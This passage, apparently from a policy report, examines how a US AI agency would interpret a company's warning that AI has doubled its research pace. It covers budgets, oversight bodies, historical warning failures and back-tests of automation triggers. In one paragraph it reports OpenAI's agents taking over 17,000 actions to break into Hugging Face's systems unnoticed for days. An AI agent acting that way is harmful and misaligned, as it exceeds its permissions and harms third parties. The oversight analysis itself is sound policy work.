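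The phrase "moderate confidence" can also be misread. US intelligence analysts use such phrases to grade their sources and reasoning, and they state the probability of the event separately. An engineer might write that they have "moderate confidence" that progress will double, meaning that there is a 60% chance. An intelligence officer could take this to mean that progress will double and that the evidence for it is fair.

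Even professionals can misread each other's warnings. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, had meant odds of about 65%, but found that a reader at the State Department had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

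### Five questions for the official

Before she advises anyone, the official has to answer five questions, and each requires something different from her office.

| Question | Skill | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the baseline? | Measuring algorithmic efficiency | Training records for several generations of models | Alder's internal records |
| What is the evidence? | Designing tests and surveys | Raw scores, original survey answers, earlier forecasts | The model, and the staff who measured it |
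| What else could explain it? | Statistics, and experience of running large AI experiments | Computing power, hiring and spending, month by month | Alder's accounts, and its agreement to run a trial |
| Are other companies at the same point? | Comparing measures that differ between companies | The same figures from rivals, and intelligence on foreign developers | Agreements with several companies, and security clearances |
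| What would change the assessment? | Forecasting | Dated predictions that could turn out wrong | Someone at Alder who has to reply |

The third question shows why she needs more than Alder's headline figure. At the illustrative baseline of 9x a year, an ordinary six months brings a 3x scale-up, with about 1.7x each from computing power and better algorithms. Suppose Alder's last six months brought 9x, with 3x from each. Progress was twice as fast as usual, but half of the acceleration came from new chips. If Alder's data centre is now full and computing power returns to its usual growth, the next six months will bring about 5.2x, which is one and a half times the normal pace. The forecast of a doubled pace would then be wrong even if AI kept helping as much as before.

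The gain from algorithms might also be partly due to the chips, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. Alder could find out by taking its newest AI tools away from a random quarter of its research teams for two months and comparing results. The trial would take time away from research, and its results would be misleading if the teams shared their discoveries. CAISI cannot order such a trial because companies work with it voluntarily.

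Alder cannot answer the fourth question, but the government might be able to, and the answer affects what officials should do. If only Alder has reached this point, restricting its research could give the government more time. If three other companies are at the same point, restricting only Alder would mostly change who is ahead. The public evidence can conflict, as it did last summer. IFP noted that Anthropic's own scores showed capabilities rising on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up as of August. By November, METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

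### Who would open the notice

CAISI is the natural recipient of a warning in the United States. It was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An earlier IFP paper on the center's funding gave a figure of about $15 million for fiscal 2026, which included part of a loan from a government technology fund.

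The $15 million pays for few people. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists 93 positions for all its AI work in fiscal 2026 in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and CAISI receives only about a fifth of the money for that work. IFP puts the full cost of a technical expert at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI could employ at most about 43 if it spent the whole $15 million on staff and overheads.

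NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, describes six teams, which cover agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier assessment, and partnerships. None was hiring. The frontier assessment team would probably receive Alder's notice. It studies how AI capabilities may develop, tests new models before release, and writes briefings on the whole field.

The center's leadership has changed repeatedly. One director lasted only days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, would fill in. In November, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent director.

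It is also unclear whom CAISI's staff work for. Formally, CAISI reports to the director of NIST. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If Alder addresses its notice to NIST, the people best able to interpret it may be working for the White House instead.

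Three other bodies might receive a notice or hear of one.

| Body | Resources | Powers over developers | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year, plus a loan | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | NIST on paper, the White House informally |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A general emergency agency, with a warning centre staffed around the clock | Receives reports, but the attorney general enforces the law | The governor |
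| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Since August 2026, can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | The UK science and technology department |

None of the four has everything that the five questions require. California's office deals mainly with fires, floods and earthquakes. It could take Alder's call at three in the morning, but it would have to find someone else to judge whether a baseline was sound. The British institute has the strongest technical team for its purpose, but Alder could decline to show it anything. The EU AI Office can require Alder to share information, but the EU's AI Act exempts research and development on models before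 they reach the market, so the office may not be able to ask for information about a model that Alder uses only to speed up its own research.

### What $84 million would buy

IFP proposes that CAISI have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. At $350,000 each, the staff would cost $64 million, and overheads of 10% would raise that to $71 million. Outside contracts and computing power would add 10% and 8% of the $71 million, bringing the total to roughly $84 million. A staff of 184 is at least four times as many people as CAISI could afford now.

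The government has asked for less. NIST's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 positions. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the new total at $28 million. Either sum is close to the $26 million that IFP estimates for a "limited" center, which could run basic tests but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The new positions include evaluation scientists, cyberattack specialists and data scientists, but none of their titles mentions AI research automation.

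More funding for CAISI has support in both the administration and Congress. Kratsios told a House hearing in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year. In June a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

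Even $84 million might be too little for this job. IFP drew up that figure to cover the tasks in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and has since called it a minimum because managing a response to automated research would probably take substantially more. Less than $6 million of the $84 million is for computing power. CAISI could test a finished model with that, but it could not repeat the training experiments behind Alder's claim, so it would still depend on Alder's records. The official also needs access, which Congress would have to grant by law.

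### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that Trump announced on October 4 is above CAISI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as joint head. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

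These people made their careers in law, finance, venture capital and business, and none is an AI researcher. But they have rank, which CAISI lacks, and Clayton can call on intelligence agencies that may know how far Chinese developers have got. If CAISI's analysts brief them well, the two groups together could interpret the warning.

Their task may affect how they read a notice. Trump told the group to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. To someone with that goal, news that an American company has doubled its research speed sounds like success, so Alder would have to explain why it was a warning.

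### Warnings that arrived and were misread

An AI development has already surprised the government despite advance warning. IFP says officials had over a year of warning that AI was approaching the ability to carry out large cyberattacks by itself, yet were largely unprepared when Claude Mythos arrived in April. The White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids and other critical systems, still had no access to the model. IFP has a reason to stress the failure because it wants more money for CAISI, but the scramble is hard to explain if officials had understood what was coming.

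Historians have studied for decades how governments can receive warnings of a surprise attack and still fail to interpret them. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examines why the United States did not foresee Japan's attack in December 1941 even though it was reading Japanese diplomatic messages. It argues that the relevant signals were buried in noise, meaning information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Plenty of evidence suggested attacks on the Philippines, Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. Analysts could easily pick out the signals about Hawaii only after the attack.

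Noise will be a problem for Alder's notice too. In the same fortnight the official might see two new models, a record test score, an executive's essay about the end of work and a routine summary from every other developer. If AI progress has doubled, some of these are also signs of it, but nobody has told the official which ones.

A clear warning can also fail if the person who receives it misunderstands it. On November 27, 1941, the War Department told General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, that Japan might take hostile action at any moment. Short thought the main danger was sabotage by local residents, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb. He cabled Washington that he had put his command on alert against sabotage, but nobody there pointed out that he had misunderstood the warning.

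To apply the lesson of Short's cable, CAISI could reply to each notice within two days with a short paragraph explaining what it thinks the notice means and what it will tell its superiors. If the official wrote that "Alder expects its models to be twice as capable", Alder's outside evaluator could correct her before the briefing. Alder shouldn't make the correction itself, because it could use the opportunity to soften the advice.

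Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, gives other examples in the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, an FBI memo from Phoenix flagged suspicious students at Arizona flight schools, and other agencies had pieces of related information, but nobody put them together. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at a contractor warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets.

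The Challenger engineers had the evidence but did not present all of it. In the debate before the launch, people looked only at flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The pattern became obvious when the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. An official who sees only Alder's most striking month is in the same position as the managers that night, and needs to see the ordinary months as well.

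The political scientist Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that reorganising the government does only a little to prevent such mistakes. He found that in the best-known failures, the leaders who received the intelligence made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected it. The usual reforms also have drawbacks. If several agencies analyse the same evidence, leaders hear more views but can choose the one they like. Appointing a devil's advocate soon becomes a ritual that nobody takes seriously. Analysts who always present the worst case cause the same warning fatigue as false alarms.

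The plan to move CAISI's leaders to the White House is a reorganisation of this kind. It would shorten the path from analyst to president, which might have helped in April. It would also make it harder for analysts to deliver assessments that the president's advisers do not want to hear. Betts's argument does not justify leaving CAISI as it is, because more funding could reduce its shortage of analysts. But a larger CAISI would not by itself change the Commerce Secretary's mind.

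*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, examines that last step in warnings about armed conflict. It treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. The recipient has to notice the warning, accept it and put it ahead of other business before acting on it. Success depends partly on who is warning and whether the recipient trusts them, and partly on whether the message includes something the recipient can do. By this standard, Alder's sentence is unlikely to work, because it comes from a company that the Secretary may distrust, and he could agree with all of it and still not know what to do next.

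Someone skilled at giving warnings can also persuade people of something false. The official should therefore judge the evidence before she works on the presentation, and keep a record of both.

### Practising with a false notice

Governments have begun to rehearse for AI incidents, as they do for hurricanes and cyberattacks. In June 2024 CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from government agencies and companies to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour simulation of a security incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise in San Francisco that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide, based on the lessons, to how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. Participants practised responding to an attack, so the exercise did little to test whether officials could interpret a forecast about the speed of research.

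*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game developed by researchers, is closer to the subject. Players run governments and AI companies through several years of rapid progress. In a 2024 paper drawing on 43 games, its organisers reported that races between the players were destabilising, that cybersecurity was often decisive, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are the organisers' impressions, and players with nothing at stake may take risks that real officials would not.

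An exercise can also reveal a weakness that nobody then fixes. In 2019 the US health department ran *Crimson Contagion*, a simulated influenza pandemic that involved a dozen states. Officials were unsure which agency was in charge, and supplies and money ran short. The department had a draft report on these problems in October. When Covid-19 reached the United States about three months later, many of the same problems recurred.

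A test of Alder's notice would be inexpensive. The organisers would write three sets of records to accompany the same forecast. In the first, AI really has doubled the pace of research. In the second, the speedup came from the chips, and in the third, someone has made an error in the baseline. Three groups of officials would each receive one set and have a day to brief a senior colleague. If all three groups gave the same advice, they would have shown that they could not interpret the notice. The officials who would handle a real notice, including a member of the task force, should take part themselves, although they are busy and will be tempted to send deputies.

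### Better notices and regular reports

The cheapest remedy is a better notice. Alder could replace its sentence with this:

> From November to April, our effective scale-up was 9x, compared with the usual 3x over six months. Half of the acceleration came from new chips. We think there is a 60% chance that our algorithms will keep improving at double their usual rate until October. If they improve by less than 1.5x from May to July, we will withdraw this forecast. We do not know whether other companies are at the same point. We recommend that CAISI ask them this week.

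The 1.5x figure lies between the 1.3x Alder would expect in three ordinary months and the 1.7x it would expect at double the rate. By August the official will have some idea whether Alder was right. She will also have an action to recommend to the Secretary. But Alder is still her only source for the numbers.

Regular reports would let her check each one against earlier ones. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, recommends requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. IFP's more detailed list includes how often people review AI's work on each type of task, how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, and how far internal models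 are ahead of public ones.

If Alder had sent such figures every month since January, the official could plot them in an afternoon and see when the change began. She could also spot any figure that Alder had quietly dropped. Preparing and reading the reports would take staff time, and some of the indicators would saturate and need replacing. IFP would leave most of this disclosure voluntary, while Chan and colleagues would make it compulsory. Compulsory reports are clearly better for interpreting a warning, because a company that can stop reporting will be most tempted to stop when the figures become alarming.

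### People inside the companies

The government needs context to interpret the figures, so both groups also want people inside the companies. Chan and colleagues propose embedded auditors, whose main job would be to supervise and check the developer's work. IFP proposes that CAISI place its own staff there, mainly to understand major research projects, internal uses of AI and attitudes to risk. Either could tell CAISI within hours whether Alder's researchers believed the forecast.

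Bank supervisors have long used this arrangement, with mixed results. Dozens of federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when one of its trading units lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data on the unit out of its regular reports to its main regulator, and that the regulator had tolerated the bank's resistance to its requests. Examiners who spend years in one bank can also come to see things the way its staff do. Rotating examiners between companies every year or so reduces this risk, but each newcomer then needs months to learn how the company works.

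CAISI would also struggle to spare the experts. It could afford at most 43, and placing three in each of five companies would take the 15 with the most useful skills.

Outside evaluators could help the government interpret the warning, and IFP wants CAISI to organise a group of them. METR's spring review of Anthropic found faults that the company had missed, but it was slow, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. A government contract could set a two-week deadline and give the evaluator the right to send its findings straight to CAISI. The field is small, though, and many evaluators have worked for the companies they assess or may want to later.

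Easterly proposes a weekly council of government security officials and technical leaders from the AI companies. The council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents is, and what to do if it is true. Its written assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would have the authority to order tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Her plan needs no new agency or law, and it directly addresses the problem of scattered signals. But a group that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week may raise many false alarms, so it would have to give equal attention to the evidence against each scenario, which Easterly also wants in the assessment.

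### When the company explains its own warning

All of these remedies rely on Alder to some extent. Its staff know the most about the forecast, and the official can understand it most quickly by calling them. But Alder's income may depend on what she concludes. Its experts could give her an accurate account that stresses the new chips if the company wants to avoid a pause, or one that stresses the danger if it wants rules that would hold back its rivals.

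An honest company can also be wrong about what its own AI agents have done. In July, OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions while breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and Easterly writes that OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. If an official had asked OpenAI for an explanation on the first day, the company might have answered honestly without helping the official understand what had happened.

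CAISI can reduce this dependence by separating facts from interpretation. Alder's staff would answer factual questions in writing, such as how much computing power the company added in March, but would not attend the meeting where officials decided what the answers meant. CAISI could then show its reasoning, without Alder's secrets, to a researcher at a competing company. A competitor is also biased, but usually in a different direction, so a point both companies agree on deserves more weight. This could add several days, and the competitor might infer confidential information about Alder from CAISI's questions. Former employees and university researchers are safer to consult, but their knowledge goes out of date within months.

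### Capture and misuse

Companies could capture a stronger CAISI so that it protected them from competitors or bad news, or politicians could misuse it. IFP requires all its proposals to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Its proposal to let CAISI sign contracts supporting developers' safety work, including subsidies for computing power, may conflict with that requirement. If CAISI had paid for Alder's monitoring system, it would have an incentive to conclude that the system works.

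Some people have already complained about political control of CAISI. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test results, and ABC News found in November that it had stopped. But in its budget request, NIST promises at least four published evaluations in 2027 even without extra money. Critics told the Associated Press that under White House influence, CAISI's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. Others said that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and funding.

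Both could be right. A president who took AI risk seriously would hear a warning sooner from an office in the White House, but that location would also make the warning easier to suppress if the president did not take the risk seriously. Officials could also misuse a confidential notice by trading shares on it or, if the White House were in a dispute with Alder's chief executive, by using it as a pretext to punish the company.

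One precaution is to give the job of interpreting warnings to people who have no power to act on them. CAISI's career staff would write the assessment, record any dissent, and send it to the White House and the leaders of the relevant congressional committees at the same time. No single office could then suppress or rewrite it unnoticed. Sending it to more people would make a leak more likely, and the White House would lose the few days of private discussion it might want in a crisis. The law would also have to protect the staff from dismissal over an unwelcome assessment. Obernolte's bill would make the center harder to abolish, but its director could still be hired and fired in the same week.

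## Testing candidate triggers against the record of 2026

CAISI does not receive monthly figures from developers, but companies and evaluators published enough data in 2026 to test some triggers. Back-testing a trigger means applying it to past data to see when it would have fired. Designers can use this to find out whether a trigger fires too late, or on a fluke, before anyone depends on it.

### How to run a back-test

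The tester starts by fixing the trigger's wording, including the baseline and the period over which she will measure any change. She then collects readings and records both the date each one describes and the date it became public. From these she works out the first day the trigger would have fired and what an outsider could have known that day.

One candidate trigger fires when AI does 25% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Anthropic's figure was 1% in March and 26% in August. The trigger would have fired in August, about six days before that month's reading if the share rose in a straight line, or about two days before if it rose exponentially.

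The figure was public by September 28, when GovAI quoted it. But in August, Anthropic was still saying publicly that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, although Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems.

A tester can easily give a trigger too much credit by using figures that nobody had at the time. In late January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a mistake in its time-horizon calculations. The tester should therefore use each figure as it stood on the date being tested.

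Hindsight can also affect the choice of threshold. A 25% threshold looks well placed partly because the reading is already known to be 26%. Of the five triggers below, only the two-month time horizon comes from a proposal published in advance that included the number.

A back-test can show when each alarm would have gone off, but not yet whether it would have been right, because nobody knows whether any developer reached the dangerous level in 2026.

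### Five triggers

The dates in this table are original calculations from published figures. METR, Epoch AI and the companies did not produce them.

| Trigger | Date | Arithmetic | Main measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon reaches two months of working time (350 hours) | Projected: July 2027 | 12 hours in February 2026, then 4.9 doublings of 3.5 months each | METR's tasks could not reliably measure more than 16 hours |
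| AI does 25% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision | Fired: August 2026 | Rise from 1% to 26% in five months | Anthropic classifies the work itself |
| The best score on Epoch's public index rises 14 points in six months, double the usual 7 | Projected: March 2027, if the pace doubled in September | About 9.5 points from May to November 2026 | One or two models determine the slope |
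| OpenAI's pre-training loss falls 0.022 in six months, double the usual 0.011 | Fired: March 2026 | 0.013 a month from February, up from 0.002 | The usual fall is so small that one model can double it |
| AI alone doubles the pace of progress at one company | Projected: January or February 2027 | 1.2x in May, 1.7x in November | AI's share of the speed-up is a judgement |

The trigger based on OpenAI's loss fired first, but outsiders could not have known at the time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published, leaving out an internal model, and found a break in February 2026. On those lines, the fall in loss over the previous six months would have reached 0.022 in March, a month after the break. OpenAI published the figures more than eight months later, on November 22. The fitted line smooths over the gaps between releases, so even an OpenAI employee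 would have had very few new models to go on in March.

The same trigger nearly fired a year too early. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, had a loss of about 0.88, compared with about 0.90 for GPT-4o. That drop of 0.02 is within rounding error of the threshold, yet OpenAI's loss then improved little until 2026. A doubling is weak evidence when the baseline is almost flat.

Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 data insight that the best score on the public index usually rises about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, whose system card had appeared about two months earlier. A rise of five points in that time is a pace of about 27 points a year, or 1.95 times the usual rate. The six-month trigger was further from firing because, if Astra was on the old trend, the best score had risen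 only about 9.5 points since May.

A shorter period would therefore have given an earlier but less reliable warning. If the gap between the two models had been six points instead of five, the pace would have been 2.3 times the usual rate. With the six-month rule, a pace that doubled exactly in early September would not set off the trigger until early March 2027.

The last trigger needs an estimate of what AI contributed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind METR's November assessment. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

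Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the research group AI Futures Project, used METR's findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by 1.7x. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. Progress was 1.9 times its normal rate, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, which added to the normal rate of 1 gives 1.7.

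In one forecast, they also assume a speed-up of 1.2x in May. On that assumption, the speed-up grew from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, and its excess over 1 doubled about every 3.3 months. If the excess keeps doubling at that rate, the speed-up will reach 2x around New Year. If it grows linearly instead, it will reach 2x at the end of February.

A trigger based on this group's forecasts would not have helped. In August, even its most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November. An official using a 5% threshold, as in the cost rule's example, would not have issued a warning. This shows the risk of relying on a single model, though one surprise doesn't show that the forecasters were careless.

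### The two-month halt

The proposal to halt development at a two-month time horizon has the widest range of possible trigger dates. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates of the doubling time also differ. The proposal assumes 3.5 months, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four, and IFP gives about seven.

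| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | November 2027 | February 2028 | August 2029 |
| 12 hours | July 2027 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 66 hours | October 2026 | November 2026 | About July 2027 |

On the most alarming assumptions, then, the halt was already due in October 2026. On the least alarming, it is almost three years away.

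Nobody could have applied the proposal when it appeared in May 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had just added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the proposed trigger of 350 hours is 22 times that limit. In November, METR added tasks that take people far longer, which makes the halt more practical. But a binding rule would have to specify whether a result on new tasks counts, and what happens if results on the old and new tasks differ.

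METR also needs at least a week or two to measure a model, and it doesn't measure every important one. Its list in May had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The halt would therefore need a deadline for testing each new model, which METR might not have the staff to meet.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It is unclear what time horizon an AI would need before a company preferred it to all its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The update favours estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, though those depend partly on staff judging their own work.

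Errors affect some triggers much more than others. The date of the halt varies by almost 13 months across the range from 5.3 to 66 hours, even with the fastest doubling. Errors matter less for Anthropic's share of lightly supervised work because it was rising so quickly. If Anthropic had wrongly counted a tenth of that work, the true share in August would have been 23.4%, and the trigger would still have fired within about two weeks. A designer should therefore compare an indicator's error with how much the indicator changes in a month. The definitions behind a fast-moving indicator still need to be checked, since a company could raise the share by supervising the same work less closely.

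### Why the indicators disagree

In August, IFP noted that Anthropic's own index was speeding up while Epoch's was not. Both could be right, because the indexes covered different models, and Anthropic could include ones that outsiders had never tested. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single jump, after which progress returned to its old rate. Adding newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made that view much harder to defend.

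Acceleration also differed between companies, and METR's estimate fell to 1.4x when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration. A trigger that covers the whole industry would have to average over such differences and could miss a single company that was advancing faster than the rest.

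The estimate also depends on where the analyst thinks the new trend began. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, its figures implied an acceleration of 1.86x if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28x if it came at Opus 4.6. A rule that required a doubling would have fired in April only if the analyst chose the later break. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's November chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The slope matters more than the jump for a warning, because a steeper slope keeps adding to capability after the one-time gain from a jump.

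Some indicators measure work, such as the amount of code merged, and others measure results. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic says lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain.

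Even when both are measured correctly, researchers' output can rise much faster than progress, as the 81x example showed. Cotra estimates that to double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as usual. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that labour would have to speed up ten times. A trigger set at doubled output per researcher could therefore fire long before one set at doubled progress.

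Whether a measure shows acceleration also depends on the type of task. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures around the time reasoning models arrived and found it in all but one. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions. Models have also improved fastest at work that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. An index of mostly checkable tasks could show a doubling while AI was still poor at choosing what to research.

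Loss and capability have not always changed together. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3 while capability rose. In 2026, loss fell quickly months before the public index showed anything unusual. A plausible reason for the delay is that outsiders can't score a model until its developer has finished training it and released it.

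The fall in loss may also have little to do with AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI might have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas AI-driven progress could continue at the new pace or accelerate.

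### Requiring one trigger, several or all

A designer who can't tell which indicator is right can combine them. This table shows when the five triggers would have set off different combination rules, using the central dates above.

| Triggers that must fire | With private company data | With public data |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | March 2026 | September 2026 at the latest |
| Any two | August 2026 | November 22, 2026 |
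| Any three | January or February 2027 | The same, if someone publishes an estimate |
| Any four | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| All five | July 2027 | July 2027 |

Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had crossed its own threshold. The rule requiring two triggers would have fired about three months before that declaration with private data, or 12 days after it with public data. But the private data came from two rival companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so only a government or an auditor with access to both could have applied the rule in August.

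Requiring more triggers to fire before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more real crossings. This can be illustrated by applying the assumptions used earlier for three measures to all five triggers: each catches 90% of real crossings and signals wrongly in 10% of quiet periods, with independent errors. Accepting any one trigger would then give a false alarm in 41% of quiet periods, while requiring all five would miss 41% of real crossings. Requiring at least two would give a false alarm in 8% of quiet periods and miss fewer than one crossing in 2,000.

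The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A large new data centre could improve a company's loss, its scores and its overall pace together. If such a shared cause sets off all five triggers in 5% of quiet periods, even the strictest rule gives a false alarm in at least 5% of them, rather than the 1 in 100,000 expected if the errors were independent.

A better rule would require one trigger based on how much of the work AI does and another based on how fast models improve. In 2026 this rule would have fired on the same dates as "any two". It would also not fire if new chips sped up improvement in both the loss and the public index while people still did the research. But it would miss a large acceleration in which people supervised AI closely throughout. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model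 training without human involvement, so progress can apparently speed up a great deal before AI can do that.

In a staged plan like Alder's, one trigger could lead to more testing, and two triggers of different kinds could lead to a formal notice. CAISI would then need enough staff to investigate alarms, most of which would be false.

### The missing figures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation, the pace of progress and human oversight. They rate three as relatively easy for companies to collect: the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than wages. Data on how researchers spend their time would take somewhat more effort to collect.

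Monthly figures on computing power would do the most to improve the back-test. They could show whether OpenAI's loss fell because it finally ran larger training runs. At any company, they would also help separate AI's contribution from that of new chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, but outsiders can't verify this. METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

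Headcount and time records would help interpret the rise from 1% to 26%. If researchers had moved from writing code to choosing experiments, AI was probably taking over real work. If they had spent the saved hours correcting AI's mistakes, the 26% would overstate the gain. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would be even better evidence, and could replace METR's guess of 80% with a measurement. But they are among the hardest metrics to collect, because a company has to withhold its best tools from some of its researchers.

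None of the five triggers measures whether people can still oversee the research. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking both how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions and how many defects in AI's work get past review. A rise in both would be cause for concern even if progress had not sped up. Counting missed defects requires staff to recheck old work, which makes it one of the most expensive metrics on the list to collect.

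Collecting such evidence from outside the companies takes many people. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would occupy about a dozen people all year. Regular reports from the companies would take less work, though someone would still have to audit them.

Companies may refuse to publish figures that help their rivals. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the event the trigger is meant to detect. If one of five equally weighted companies doubled its pace and the other four did not change, the industry average would rise to only 1.2 times its previous level. The government would therefore need each company's figures, even if the public saw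 only the average.
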